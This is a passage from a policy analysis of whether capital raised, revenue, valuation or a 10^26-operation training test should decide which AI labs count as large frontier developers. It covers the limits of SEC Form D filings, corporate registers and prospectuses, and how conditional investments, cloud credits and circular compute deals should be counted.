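Twelve companies is a very small sample, and the score depends largely on which companies are chosen. Replacing Perplexity and Figure AI with two independent labs that had each raised $2 billion would cut the capital test's mistakes at the $1 billion threshold from six to four. Adding Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, which fund their models from group money, would raise the capital test's mistakes from six to nine and leave the revenue test's unchanged. There is no official list of frontier labs from which to draw a fair sample. Epoch AI, whose documentation counts 11 companies, has no formal criteria for choosing them and has left out Alibaba for lack of data.

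The totals show fairly reliably that a revenue test misses young independent labs and a capital test misses labs inside larger groups. Neither result depends on one unusual company, but the totals can't show which test is better.

The comparison also changes once the 10^26 test comes first, as it does in the state laws. None of the three wrongly covered companies is known to have trained a model that large, so they would drop out. Capital would then make three mistakes at the lower lines, against three to five for revenue. But the first step would also remove some labs that the sample treats as correct. Thinking Machines Lab released its first model in July, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives its size as 41 billion active parameters (the part of the model that works on any one piece of text) and its training data as 45 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A common rule of thumb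 allows six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

That is about a ninth of the legal threshold. Computing used for reinforcement learning also counts, but it would have to be eight times the amount used in this first stage to reach the threshold. Judging by that model, Thinking Machines Lab isn't a frontier developer yet, and no size test would change its duties.

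### Labs that a parent company pays for

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division don't need outside investors because their parent companies can fund them from advertising profits. A test based on capital raised wouldn't count any of this money. Any test that left out Google DeepMind would be hard to defend, so capital raised can't be the only measure of size.

The state laws deal with corporate groups by adding affiliates' revenue together. Adding up capital raised in the same way would identify frontier developers only by luck. Meta would meet the test because Facebook's 2012 IPO raised $16 billion, but most of that went to existing shareholders, and the company received the rest years before it trained a large language model. A family-owned conglomerate that had never sold shares could spend as much on AI as Meta and have raised nothing.

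Elon Musk's xAI moved from one category to the other when it merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. It had raised $12.5 billion when investors valued it at $50 billion, according to aifunding.me, and it raised more before the merger. Altss now thinks the lab's prospects depend on how long SpaceX can subsidise it. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, but a regulator can't tell from that total how much SpaceX will spend on models and how much on rockets. If SpaceX later pays for xAI from its profits, the money won't appear in any funding total.

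Legislators could count a parent's payments to its lab as capital raised. This might work for DeepSeek, a separate company that the hedge fund High-Flyer funded in its early years. It wouldn't work for Meta, whose AI lab is a division with a budget but no shares of its own. A regulator would have to measure the division's spending instead of capital raised.

DeepSeek is the hardest case in the sample because a revenue test may miss it too. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The income of the hedge fund High-Flyer would count if the same person controls it and DeepSeek, but a hedge fund's revenue can be large one year and small the next.

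### Money for other purposes

A regulator also can't tell from a funding total what the money is for. Databricks has raised more than Safe Superintelligence but works mostly on software for storing and analysing companies' data. Figure AI trains models, but they are for controlling robots.

The difficulty is greatest with new companies, which have no record to judge by. According to news items collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a startup that has hired 43 people and aims to speed up science with AI. It might train a large general model or use other developers' models to run experiments, and a capital test would treat it the same way in either case.

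Asking companies how they plan to spend a funding round wouldn't help much. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, it said it expected the money to advance safety research, expand computing capacity and scale its products (Anthropic, 2026). That is probably true, but it gives no amounts, and a company that did give amounts could change them the next month.

The 10^26 test is a better answer to this problem because a company that has trained a very large model has shown that it spent at least some of its money on training.

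### How much warning a funding round gives

The main advantage of counting capital is that the money comes first. Three labs give some idea of how far ahead.

Anthropic closed a $580 million round in April 2022, which took its total capital raised past $500 million, and launched its first public model, Claude, 11 months later. Anthropic (2025) reports that its revenue reached a rate of about $1 billion a year at the beginning of 2025. It had only just reached that rate, so its revenue for 2024 as a whole was much lower, probably below $500 million. In the first half of 2025 alone it took in $1.2 billion. If California's law had been in force throughout, Anthropic would probably have become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2026, nearly three years after Claude's launch. A $500 million capital threshold would have covered it more than three and a half years earlier. The level of the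 threshold matters a good deal, because Anthropic's total reached $1 billion only around the time Claude launched.

Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in its first round in 2025 and released Inkling about a year later. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* also mentions the round.

SSI has gone longest without releasing a model. It raised its first $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese news report. In late August 2026, 23 months after the first round, Globes still described SSI's first model as imminent.

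The useful warning is shorter than the full gap of one to two years, which would be long enough to write a safety framework and hire an auditor. The gap is measured to a model's release, but a frontier developer's duties begin with training. Labs rarely announce when they start a training run, so we don't know how many months to subtract. A lab that uses its best model only in-house might never announce it.

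Identifying labs early also catches some that will not build anything dangerous for years, or ever. SSI had billions of dollars for well over a year before the Nvidia deal, which SiliconANGLE expects to raise SSI's computing capacity by an "order of magnitude". A law based on capital alone would have made SSI publish frameworks and pay for audits while it did research at a smaller scale. If the law applied only to developers that had also done a training run above 10^26 operations, SSI would have had no duties in the meantime but could have known from the start which tier it would join. California asked for something close to this when it told the Department of Technology to consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered.

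Funding rounds give no advance warning of large training runs at labs inside larger groups. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek itself, so outsiders could not have learned from a funding round that DeepSeek was about to train a large model.

### A total that never falls

Inflection AI raised about $1.5 billion to build a personal assistant on its own large models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to business customers. If the threshold were $1 billion of capital raised to date, Inflection would count as a large developer for as long as it existed. A lab that stopped training frontier models would also stay covered under the 10^26 test, because California's definition includes anyone who "has trained" one, however long ago.

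This seems unfair to a lab that has really changed course, and it wastes a regulator's time. The simplest remedy is to count only capital raised recently, as the FRONTIER Act does with spending over 36 months. Under a 36-month limit, SSI's first $1 billion would stop counting in September 2027.

If a test counts only capital raised within a set window, a lab that raised a large sum once and spent it slowly could leave the window with most of the money unspent. By Mowshowitz's reading of its accounts, Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before its flotation. This was partly because its operations had begun to generate cash, bringing in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

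A better rule would keep the running total but let a developer apply to leave the upper tier by showing that it had stopped training frontier models and no longer had the funds to start again. This puts the work on the developer, which has the information. It adds no work for active labs, since they would have no grounds to apply.

A fixed line can also have the opposite fault of covering too many labs, because it becomes easier to cross as funding rounds grow. The essay *Trends in economic inputs to AI* found that capital received was tripling every year at some companies. After three years at that pace, a typical round would be 27 times as large, and a $1 billion line that once picked out the leaders would cover labs far behind them. As with a spending line, this is a fault only if lawmakers are more worried about whatever comes next than about a fixed level of ability.

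### Would valuation do better?

Valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, might seem a better guide than capital raised because it reflects what they expect the company to achieve. It can also fall, so a lab that gave up on frontier models would eventually leave the tier.

But a lab's valuation changes too fast to be a stable legal threshold. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, and its IPO in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, as Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports. OpenAI's valuation rose from the $852 billion that Fortune (2026) reported in June to $1.25 trillion in November. Valuations could fall as quickly, so a drop in the stock market could release a lab from its duties while all its models stayed in use.

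A private company's valuation can go out of date because it changes only when somebody buys shares. SSI's valuation rose from about $5 billion in September 2024 to $32 billion in April 2025, although the company had no product. SiliconANGLE was still using the $32 billion figure in July 2026, after Nvidia had agreed to invest billions more. A lab can also put off setting a price by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares later. Anthropic had to record an accounting charge of $72.4 billion when its convertible notes rose in value. Nolan identifies that charge as most of the company's $80.7 billion loss for the half-year. A capital test avoids this distortion if it counts only the cash that investors paid for the notes.

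Valuation doesn't separate model developers from other companies either. Investors valued Figure AI at $39 billion in September 2025, more than SSI. In the sample of twelve, a $10 billion valuation threshold would wrongly cover Databricks, Perplexity and Figure AI, and would miss DeepSeek and probably Reflection AI, which investors valued at $8 billion in October 2025. That makes five mistakes if the parent's market value counts for Google DeepMind and Meta, one fewer than a test based on capital raised. The improvement comes entirely from counting the parents' value, and a revenue test already covers both companies.

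## What do Form D and other filings reveal about a lab's funding?

A capital test needs a figure for each lab that a regulator could defend if the lab disputed it. Most public figures come from press reports and commercial databases, which a regulator could hardly use as the basis for an enforcement case. The obvious official source in the United States is Form D, a short notice that companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after selling securities privately. Anyone can read it for free, usually within weeks of the first sale. But many companies never file one, and those that do often don't have to keep it up to date.

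### The fields of Form D

According to the SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017), a company must file a Form D if it has sold unregistered securities under Rule 504 or Rule 506 of Regulation D, or under section 4(a)(5) of the Securities Act. Rule 506 matters most for AI labs because it sets no limit on the amount raised. The company must file within 15 days after the first sale, which happens when the first investor is irrevocably committed by contract to invest. The notice can therefore appear before the company has received any money.

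| Field | What the company enters | What a regulator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Company and related persons | Legal name, address, executives, directors and promoters | Who owns the company |
| Industry | A broad category, such as "other technology" | Whether the company trains AI models |
| Revenue | A range, from none to over $100 million, or a refusal to answer | Whether revenue is above $500 million |
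| Type of security | Equity, debt or another type | The share price, the company's valuation, and the split between debt and equity |
| Total offering | The amount the company plans to sell | Whether it will sell that much |
| Amount sold and amount remaining | The figures when the company files | Later sales, and how much investors have paid in cash |
| Investors | How many have invested, and the smallest investment accepted | Their names, unless they are also directors or promoters |
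| Payments out of the proceeds | Sales commissions and money going to executives, directors or promoters | What the rest of the money is for |

The amount sold on a Form D can be a poor guide to how much a lab raised, because a change in that amount or in the number of investors doesn't require an amendment. Suppose a lab is raising $3 billion. Its first investor commits $50 million on 1 March, and the lab files on 16 March, reporting $50 million sold and $2.95 billion remaining. The lab would have to file an update after a year only if it were still selling. If it sells the rest by June and closes the round, the public record could permanently show $50 million sold.

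The planned total on a Form D doesn't reliably show how much a company raised. The company can cut that total to any amount, or raise it by up to 10%, without amending the form, so a form that lists $3 billion could describe a round of $300 million or $3.3 billion. Some companies file before selling anything and enter zero for the amount sold, as the National Law Review explains. They don't need to amend the form just to report the first sale, according to SEC staff answers that PwC reproduces.

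Amendments can reveal a little more about a lab's funding. The federal regulation *Form D, notice of sales of securities under Regulation D*, published online in the eCFR, requires a company that amends its form for any reason to update every answer. A lab that appointed a director while still selling shares would probably have to amend the form, and the new version would show how much it had sold by then.

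### Funding that needs no Form D

Under Regulation D's safe harbour, a company that meets the conditions can be sure that its sale counts as private. A company can also rely directly on section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which exempts any sale that doesn't involve a public offering, and then it doesn't file Form D. But it may have to deal with securities regulators in each state where its investors are, whereas Rule 506 overrides most state requirements. A lab with a hundred investors in twenty states therefore has a good reason to use Rule 506, though a lab with two investors in California could easily manage without it.

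A company that uses Rule 506 but fails to file Form D still keeps the exemption. The SEC confirmed this in 2009 guidance, and regulators long treated late filing as a minor offence, according to the National Law Review. But a court can bar a company from using Regulation D again, and the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner warned startups in January 2025 about SEC enforcement actions over unfiled forms. The firm added that missing forms can create extra legal work when a company goes public. These risks would not much worry a well-funded lab that valued secrecy.

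Sales made wholly outside the United States can fall under Regulation S, an exemption that doesn't require a Form D. A French lab that sold shares only to European investors would file nothing with the SEC. Foreign companies that sell to American institutions often rely on section 4(a)(2), especially for debt, and that exemption doesn't require a Form D either. JD Supra calls the Form D data on foreign issuers "quite incomplete" for that reason.

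Form D filings also tend to leave out borrowing, because securities law generally doesn't treat an ordinary bank loan as a sale of securities. Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* describes a loan to a subsidiary of Elon Musk's lab. A Form D search would probably miss this loan, even though the money can buy the same chips as $2 billion from shareholders.

These rules didn't change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. The eCFR text, current to June 2026, dates the last amendment to 2016, and a mid-August copy on CustomsMobile has the same exceptions. Cravath (2026) lists several SEC reforms under way in August, including changes to registered offerings and tender offers, but has no heading for Form D.

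SEC (2013) proposed strengthening Form D by asking for more information and taking into account whether a company had filed properly over the previous five years, but the commission never adopted the plan. More recently, an SEC commissioner recommended penalties for not filing and a closing statement of the amount actually raised, according to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer. Those two changes would fix the form's worst faults as a test of capital raised.

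### How many companies file

The best evidence on missing forms comes from *Strategic Regulatory Non-Disclosure*, by Hanley and Yu, two finance professors at Lehigh University. They looked for a matching Form D within 90 days of each of 44,049 venture capital rounds, raised by 18,849 companies from 2009 to 2019. They report that about 58% of the rounds had none, though their counts of matched rounds imply about 61%. More than half of the companies had never filed for any round.

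Late filing is a smaller problem. About 80% of the companies that filed did so within 15 days of the first sale, and most of the others filed soon after. These figures somewhat overstate how promptly companies file, because Hanley and Yu excluded forms filed more than 180 days after the first sale.

Many of these omissions may be legal. If a company files nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it relied on section 4(a)(2) or broke the rules. Hanley and Yu tried to find out using California, where companies that don't use Rule 506 usually have to send the state a notice instead. Among rounds with no Form D in which a California company sold to at least one California venture investor, more than 54% had no state notice either. This suggests, though only indirectly, that much of the failure to file is non-compliance.

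The companies seem to have reasons for not filing. Yu told Croft, in *The Case of the Missing Form D*, that they weigh the risk of detection against "the benefit of withholding proprietary information". Companies were less likely to file if they were young or in high technology, and filing rates fell after 2009, when the SEC made electronic filing compulsory and the forms became easy to search. Some venture funds had already begun to forbid companies to file without their consent. The risk of punishment was small. About 5,000 companies in Hanley and Yu's sample filed no form. Hanley and Yu cite a count of 210 SEC cases over unregistered offerings in 2014 and 2015, almost all of which involved more serious violations.

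It is hard to say how far this applies to frontier labs. Larger rounds were more likely to have a form, with an increase of one standard deviation in the logged size of the round raising the chance by about nine percentage points. Press coverage of the previous round raised it by about six. A lab that raises billions with press coverage should therefore file more often than most startups. But the companies in the study that filed had raised only $43 million on average, and these relationships may not hold for rounds a hundred times as large.

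The study also can't count rounds that companies hid from both the SEC and the commercial database it starts from, a gap that matters more for regulation than for finance. The SEC can't count them either. *Capital Raising in the U.S.* (Bauguess, Gullapalli and Ivanov, 2018) puts the money raised through unregistered offerings in 2017 at more than $3.0 trillion. But SEC economists quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *The SEC Really Does Not Know How Much is Being Raised* acknowledge that some companies may not file, and that none has to report its final total.

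### Checking the filings of four labs

xAI shows what Form D can do. Its filing of December 2023 listed an offering of $1 billion, of which it had sold $134.7 million, according to TechYes' *Xai elon musk securities offering* (2023), a copy of a press report. The form also mentioned a "binding and enforceable agreement" to sell the remaining $865.3 million.

A $500 million threshold would cover xAI only if the law counted binding promises as well as the amount sold. The filing's wording is also puzzling. The SEC dates a first sale from an investor's irrevocable commitment, so an investor who was fully committed to buying the rest would seem to have bought it already. Perhaps the agreement had conditions, which the form has no field to record.

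Later reports don't settle whether the rest of the money arrived. xAI raised $6 billion in the spring of 2024 and another $6 billion that December, which took its total to $12 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Raises £4.78B to Ramp up R&D Across His Firms*. If the whole $1 billion from 2023 had come in separately, the total would have been about $13 billion. Either the spring round absorbed the missing $865 million, or investors never paid it, or the reported total was rounded.

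The filing for the second $6 billion is clearer. In its *Form D* (2024), filed on 5 December, xAI claimed the exemption under Rule 506(b). OODA Loop's *xAI Valuation Reaches Over $40 Billion After $6 Billion Funding Round* reports that the form showed $6 billion from 97 investors. The smallest investment was $77,593, and the average was about $62 million. The form didn't name the investors, but xAI later did, confirming some earlier press reports. They included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which a regulator would want to know because chipmakers can supply computing as well as cash.

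A Form D would have been less helpful for xAI's next big round. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) notes that xAI didn't separate debt from equity, and Form D has no field for the split. The borrower may also be a different company from the one a regulator searches for. Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering* names X.AI LLC and X.AI Co Issuer Corp. as the issuers, while X.AI Corp. filed the 2024 form.

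SSI, Thinking Machines Lab and Anthropic are harder to check because there seem to be no press reports of a Form D from any of them, so the public figures for their funding come from other sources. They may still have filed, since a form under an unfamiliar legal name is easy to overlook.

Figures for SSI's funding come mostly from the press. Exa's *How Much Did SSI Raise?*, an automated summary, adds up three rounds to reach $8 billion. SSI announced the first, of $1 billion. The figures for the other two, $2 billion and $5 billion, come from news reports, so public evidence for seven-eighths of the total depends on journalists' sources.

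The first big round at Thinking Machines Lab also became public through unnamed sources. In June 2025 Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that it was close to $2 billion, and both the lab's spokesperson and the investors declined to comment. Among commercial databases, Sacra's *Thinking Machines* gives a total of $2 billion, while Raising.fi's *Thinking Machines Lab* gives $4 billion from two rounds, in April and July 2025. Raising.fi probably counted the same round twice, once when the lab was seeking the money and again when the round closed. Preqin's *Thinking Machines Lab, Inc* says that the lab "specializes in AI-driven data analytics", so a regulator who searched that database for frontier labs might miss it.

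Anthropic's prospectus provides a check on the databases. Forge's *Anthropic stock* puts the company's total funding at $118.15 billion, while Mowshowitz takes a figure of $141 billion from the prospectus. Anthropic announced a $65 billion round in May, but Forge lists only $41.29 billion for it, under the label "Series H-1", probably because it recorded only one part of the round. Replacing Forge's figure for the round with Anthropic's brings the total to $141.86 billion, close to the prospectus figure.

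These errors would make little difference to which labs a $1 billion threshold covers. Anthropic, SSI and Thinking Machines Lab exceed it whichever figure is used, and so does xAI from 2024. The errors matter when a lab is near the threshold, which is also when a capital test would give its earliest warning.

### Company registers, investors' accounts and prospectuses

A regulator who finds no Form D can check the lab's corporate charter. Most American startups incorporate in Delaware, where a company must amend its charter before it issues more shares than the charter allows. The charters of venture-backed companies usually state the original price of each class of preferred share, so multiplying that price by the number of authorised shares gives an upper limit on the money raised from that class.

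Forge's figures for Anthropic show how far the limit can exceed the amount raised. At $589.01 a share, raising $41.29 billion would mean selling about 70 million shares, and raising $65 billion would mean selling about 110 million. A charter authorising 110 million shares would be consistent with either amount, because a company doesn't have to sell every share it authorises.

Charters also miss money that investors provide before receiving shares, through convertible notes or similar contracts called SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity). *Hidden Startup Fundraising on SAFEs Surged to 13.5B* (Walker, 2026), from the share-registry company Carta, reports that startups raised $13.5 billion this way in 2025, up from $3.5 billion in 2021. Some states also put less online. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a Nevada state record, shows that X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023, about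 nine months before the $1 billion filing. In mid-April, the record listed only two filings, including an initial list of officers.

The British register is much better. A UK company must report new shares within a month, and its return shows how much investors have paid on each share, how much they still owe, and whether they paid in something other than cash. Anyone can read the return for free. French companies also register increases in share capital, but registered capital counts shares at their face value, which may be a tiny fraction of the price. A reader has to find the rest of the price, called the premium, in the accompanying documents. Neither register helps much with American labs, whose investors buy shares in the US parent.

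Listed investors' accounts provide a partial check from the other side of the deal. A company such as Nvidia publishes accounts every quarter and may describe its largest investments. But it doesn't have to name every lab it backs, and $5 billion may be too small a share of its assets to require a separate explanation. The accounts also leave out whatever private funds put into the same round. (Suppliers' accounts are better evidence of computing contracts than of funding.)

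A prospectus, the document a company publishes before listing its shares, is the most complete public record. It includes audited accounts and must list the unregistered securities the company sold in the previous three years and the exemption it used for each sale, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. The attached contracts can also reveal payment terms. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

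A prospectus also comes very late. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, and the public version followed on 26 October, more than three and a half years after Claude launched. By then Anthropic had far more than $500 million in revenue, so a capital test would have added nothing. The three-year list wouldn't have had to include the 2022 round that took Anthropic's total past $500 million. A lab with no revenue may never publish a prospectus.

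Commercial databases are the easiest to use, but they can't supply facts that companies withhold. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists a $4 billion investment from November 2024 without a valuation or share price, and uses the announcement date because it doesn't have the closing date.

The table rates each record by California's criteria for a good definition.

| Record | How early? | How simple? | Can an outsider verify the total? |
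|---|---|---|---|
| Form D | 15 days after the first sale | Simple to read, but often missing or out of date | Only partly |
| Delaware charter | Usually before the sale | Needs some calculation | No, it gives only an upper limit |
| UK register | Within a month | Simple | Yes, for shares in UK companies |
| French register | Soon after the sale | Needs several documents | Mostly, for shares in French companies |
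| Listed investors' accounts | Usually within months | Hard to separate one lab from others | Only that investor's part |
| Prospectus | Often years later | Long, but complete | Yes |
| Commercial database | Within days of an announcement | Very simple | No, the sources are often private |

### What a power to demand records would add

A regulator with legal power to see a lab's records could ask for its share register, its signed agreements with investors and its bank statements. These would show what investors had promised, under what conditions, and when they paid. With them, a regulator could quickly account for xAI's missing $865 million. They would also cover loans, convertible notes and sales made abroad, which no single public record does.

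Each year, the lab could send the regulator a one-page return instead of all these documents. The return would list the cash the lab had received, the binding promises still unpaid, the conditional promises and the lab's borrowing. The regulator could ask for the documents if something looked wrong. An executive could sign the return and be accountable for it, as the SEC commissioner suggested for Form D.

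Putting this duty in an AI law would also avoid a dispute about the SEC's powers. *A Corporate Governance Proposal for Reforming Regulation D*, a comment in the UCLA Law Review, warns that adding requirements to Form D could exceed the authority Congress gave the agency.

They would have to decide who must send the return. New York and Illinois will require statements about ownership, but only from large frontier developers, and a return used to determine which developers are large can't be required only from those already known to be. Requiring it from every frontier developer would cover labs that have started a training run above 10^26 operations, but not a lab that had raised $3 billion and was still preparing its first run. Form D is a useful lead for finding such labs, despite its faults. A regulator could set an alert for any technology company that lists an offering above $500 million,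 then write to ask what the money is for.

Labs would object that their funding is a trade secret, and Hanley and Yu's results suggest many startups worry about this. Keeping the returns confidential would answer most of that objection, but then nobody outside the regulator could check the result, and an outside check is one of the things California wants from a definition. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the amounts secret and publish only whether each lab was above the threshold. Journalists and rival labs could then challenge a classification that didn't fit a lab's known funding rounds.

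## How should instalments and computing supplied by investors be counted?

A regulator with access to a lab's contracts would know what investors had promised and paid, but would still have to decide which amounts to count. A lab can announce $3 billion and receive only $600 million when the deal closes. The rest may depend on a technical milestone, a stock market listing or a later decision by the investor, and some of it may arrive as computing time instead of money.

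How instalments and computing are counted can determine whether a lab falls above or below a $1 billion threshold. The most sensible rule is probably to count cash when the lab receives it, and promised money once payment depends only on the passage of time. Computing supplied by investors should count at its market price.

### What investors promised and what they paid

OpenAI and Anthropic would be far above any likely threshold however a regulator counted their money. Their deals are useful examples because listed investors have published many of the terms, and a smaller lab could agree to similar terms in private.

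| Deal | Headline amount | What payment depended on | Paid by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank in OpenAI, 2025 | Up to $40 billion, including co-investors | OpenAI's restructuring, for half of the total | SoftBank's whole share, $30 billion |
| SoftBank in OpenAI, 2026 | $30 billion | Three dates | $20 billion by 1 July, with the last $10 billion due on 1 October |
| Nvidia in OpenAI, 2025 | Up to $100 billion | A final contract, then each new gigawatt of data centres | Nothing under this plan, which a $30 billion share purchase replaced |
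| Amazon in OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | For $35 billion: a secret milestone, a listing or Amazon's choice | All $50 billion |
| Amazon in Anthropic, 2026 | Up to $25 billion | For $20 billion: Amazon's delivery of computing capacity | $10 billion by 30 June |

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made its first large commitment to OpenAI in March 2025. The original terms let it cut the total from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure its business by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) reports payments of $7.5 billion in April and $22.5 billion on 26 December. For more than eight months between those payments, SoftBank had paid less than a fifth of the $40 billion headline figure.

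Other investors supplied the rest of the $40 billion. If a regulator credited the full amount to SoftBank and then added the amounts the co-investors announced, it would count about $10 billion twice.

The 2026 deal was simpler. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) set three payments of $10 billion for 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) confirms that the first payment arrived on time, and SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) confirms the second. SoftBank borrowed the full $10 billion each time from a loan facility it had arranged in March. The borrowing matters a good deal until the money reaches the lab, because an investor that can't borrow may not be able to pay, but it makes no difference afterwards.

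### Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent

In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent, which sets out what two companies plan to agree. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" (NVIDIA, 2025). A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power that AI companies use as a rough measure of a data centre's computing capacity. OpenAI planned to install at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, so it would have received about $10 billion per gigawatt if the investment were paid evenly. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026.

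The companies never turned the letter into a contract. That December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors there was still no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately (Fortune, 2026).

eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) reports that the companies then abandoned the plan in favour of a $30 billion purchase of shares. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, gives the same account and credits it to the Financial Times. GeekWire includes Nvidia's $30 billion in the $110 billion round that OpenAI announced a week later, but gives no dates for paying it.

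If a law counted announced investments, OpenAI's total would have risen by $100 billion in September and fallen by $70 billion in February. OpenAI would have been a large developer throughout, but a small lab whose announced funding changed in this way might have hired auditors and written a safety framework because of money that no investor had committed to pay.

### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

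Amazon announced its $50 billion investment in OpenAI as a single figure, but the contract divided it into two parts. Amazon would buy $15 billion of shares by the end of March 2026. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) let it buy the other $35 billion of shares whenever it liked, but required it to buy them if OpenAI gave notice of a stock market listing or reached a milestone that the published copy of the contract leaves out.

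Amazon (2026) reports in its first-quarter accounts that the obligation would lapse at the end of 2028. GeekWire points out that it would also lapse if the two companies ended a separate collaboration agreement, which isn't public.

The promise was otherwise strong. Amazon's parent company guaranteed the payment, and OpenAI could ask a court to enforce it. A promise can therefore be binding even if it depends on something that may never happen, so a law that counts "binding commitments" has to specify whether it includes conditional ones.

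Outsiders couldn't have judged how likely the payment was, because the published contract omits the milestone, some of the events that would have released Amazon, and two conditions about the companies' commercial agreements.

Amazon paid the $35 billion even though OpenAI had not listed its shares. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon put in $13.7 billion between April and June and the last $21.3 billion some time after 30 June. Amazon didn't explain the payments. OpenAI may have reached the secret milestone, or Amazon may have chosen to buy without it. A rule that counted the $35 billion in February would have turned out to be right, but nobody outside the two companies could have known that in advance.

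Most of the money in Amazon's 2026 agreement with Anthropic depends on Amazon delivering computing capacity under a cloud contract. After buying $5 billion of shares, Amazon offered a financing facility of up to $20 billion. Anthropic could draw nothing from it at the start. Amazon makes more of the facility available as it delivers the capacity, and Anthropic decides whether to take the cash in exchange for notes or shares.

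Amazon could also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, but any investment would reduce the $20 billion facility by the same amount. Amazon used the option in full, leaving $15 billion in the facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Adding up the parts of the deal ($5 billion, $20 billion and $5 billion) gives $30 billion, but Anthropic could receive at most $25 billion. Google has a similar option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the flotation price, and using it would shrink a linked financing agreement.

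Google can attach revenue targets to $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic. Such targets make that money less useful for a capital test, because Anthropic may receive it only after its sales have grown, when a revenue test may already cover the company.

A regulator can also misjudge how much a lab has received by relying on investors' balance sheets. At the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic shares at $32.0 billion and its Anthropic convertible notes at $42.2 billion. It had paid $8.0 billion for all of them. The combined value of $74.2 billion was about nine times the cash Anthropic had received from Amazon.

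### Computing in place of cash

Investors can supply computing as cloud credits. The cloud company gives the lab a balance, and each hour of chip time reduces it. The lab can't use the balance to pay staff or buy chips from anyone else, and credits often expire. An investor may ask for shares in return or may give the credits away to win the lab as a customer.

Discounts on computing are harder to spot. If a lab pays $60 million for computing that would cost another customer $100 million, its accounts show only the $60 million. The $40 million discount is as useful to the lab as a gift of the same size, but there may be no invoice for it.

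Some investors pay cash and require the lab to spend much of it on their own cloud services. The best official account of these deals is a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. Its staff used the agency's legal powers to obtain documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the partnerships included this spending requirement and that developers could also get computing at a discount.

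The commission was concerned about competition, because a lab that has to spend its money with one cloud company can't easily move to another, and rival labs may struggle to get chips. Its staff weren't considering which labs a safety law should cover, but their findings mean that a regulator can't treat a lab's funding and cloud contracts separately, since one may be a condition of the other.

Later deals are much larger. When Amazon announced its $50 billion investment, it also said OpenAI would use two gigawatts of capacity from Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. OpenAI expanded an existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036.

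In another arrangement, the lab may never handle the cash. Rijo describes $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom that pay Anthropic's rent for chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so Anthropic would owe about $130 after three years for every $100 of rent. A test that counted only cash from shareholders would miss the whole amount, while one that counted borrowing would add each portion when Anthropic used the notes.

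### One sum under two headings

Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab, on condition that the lab spends $800 million of that on the company's services. The lab has raised $1 billion and has a compute commitment of $800 million. Adding the two gives $1.8 billion, but the lab has $800 million of computing and $200 million to spend as it likes.

As the lab pays its cloud bills, the $800 million goes back to the investor as revenue. Critics call this circular financing, and usually complain that it makes demand for the cloud company's services look stronger than it is, which matters to anyone thinking of buying the company's shares.

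Circularity matters much less to a safety regulator, because a lab can train a dangerous model on the chips no matter where the money goes afterwards. The regulator should therefore count circular money once, since leaving it out would be as serious a mistake as counting it twice.

Most of the money in the largest cloud contracts can't come from the cloud provider's own investment in the developer. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI would cover at most 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud. Since 2023, Amazon has invested or offered to invest up to $33 billion in Anthropic, which is 30% of Anthropic's $110 billion commitment. The labs have to get the rest from customers, lenders or other investors.

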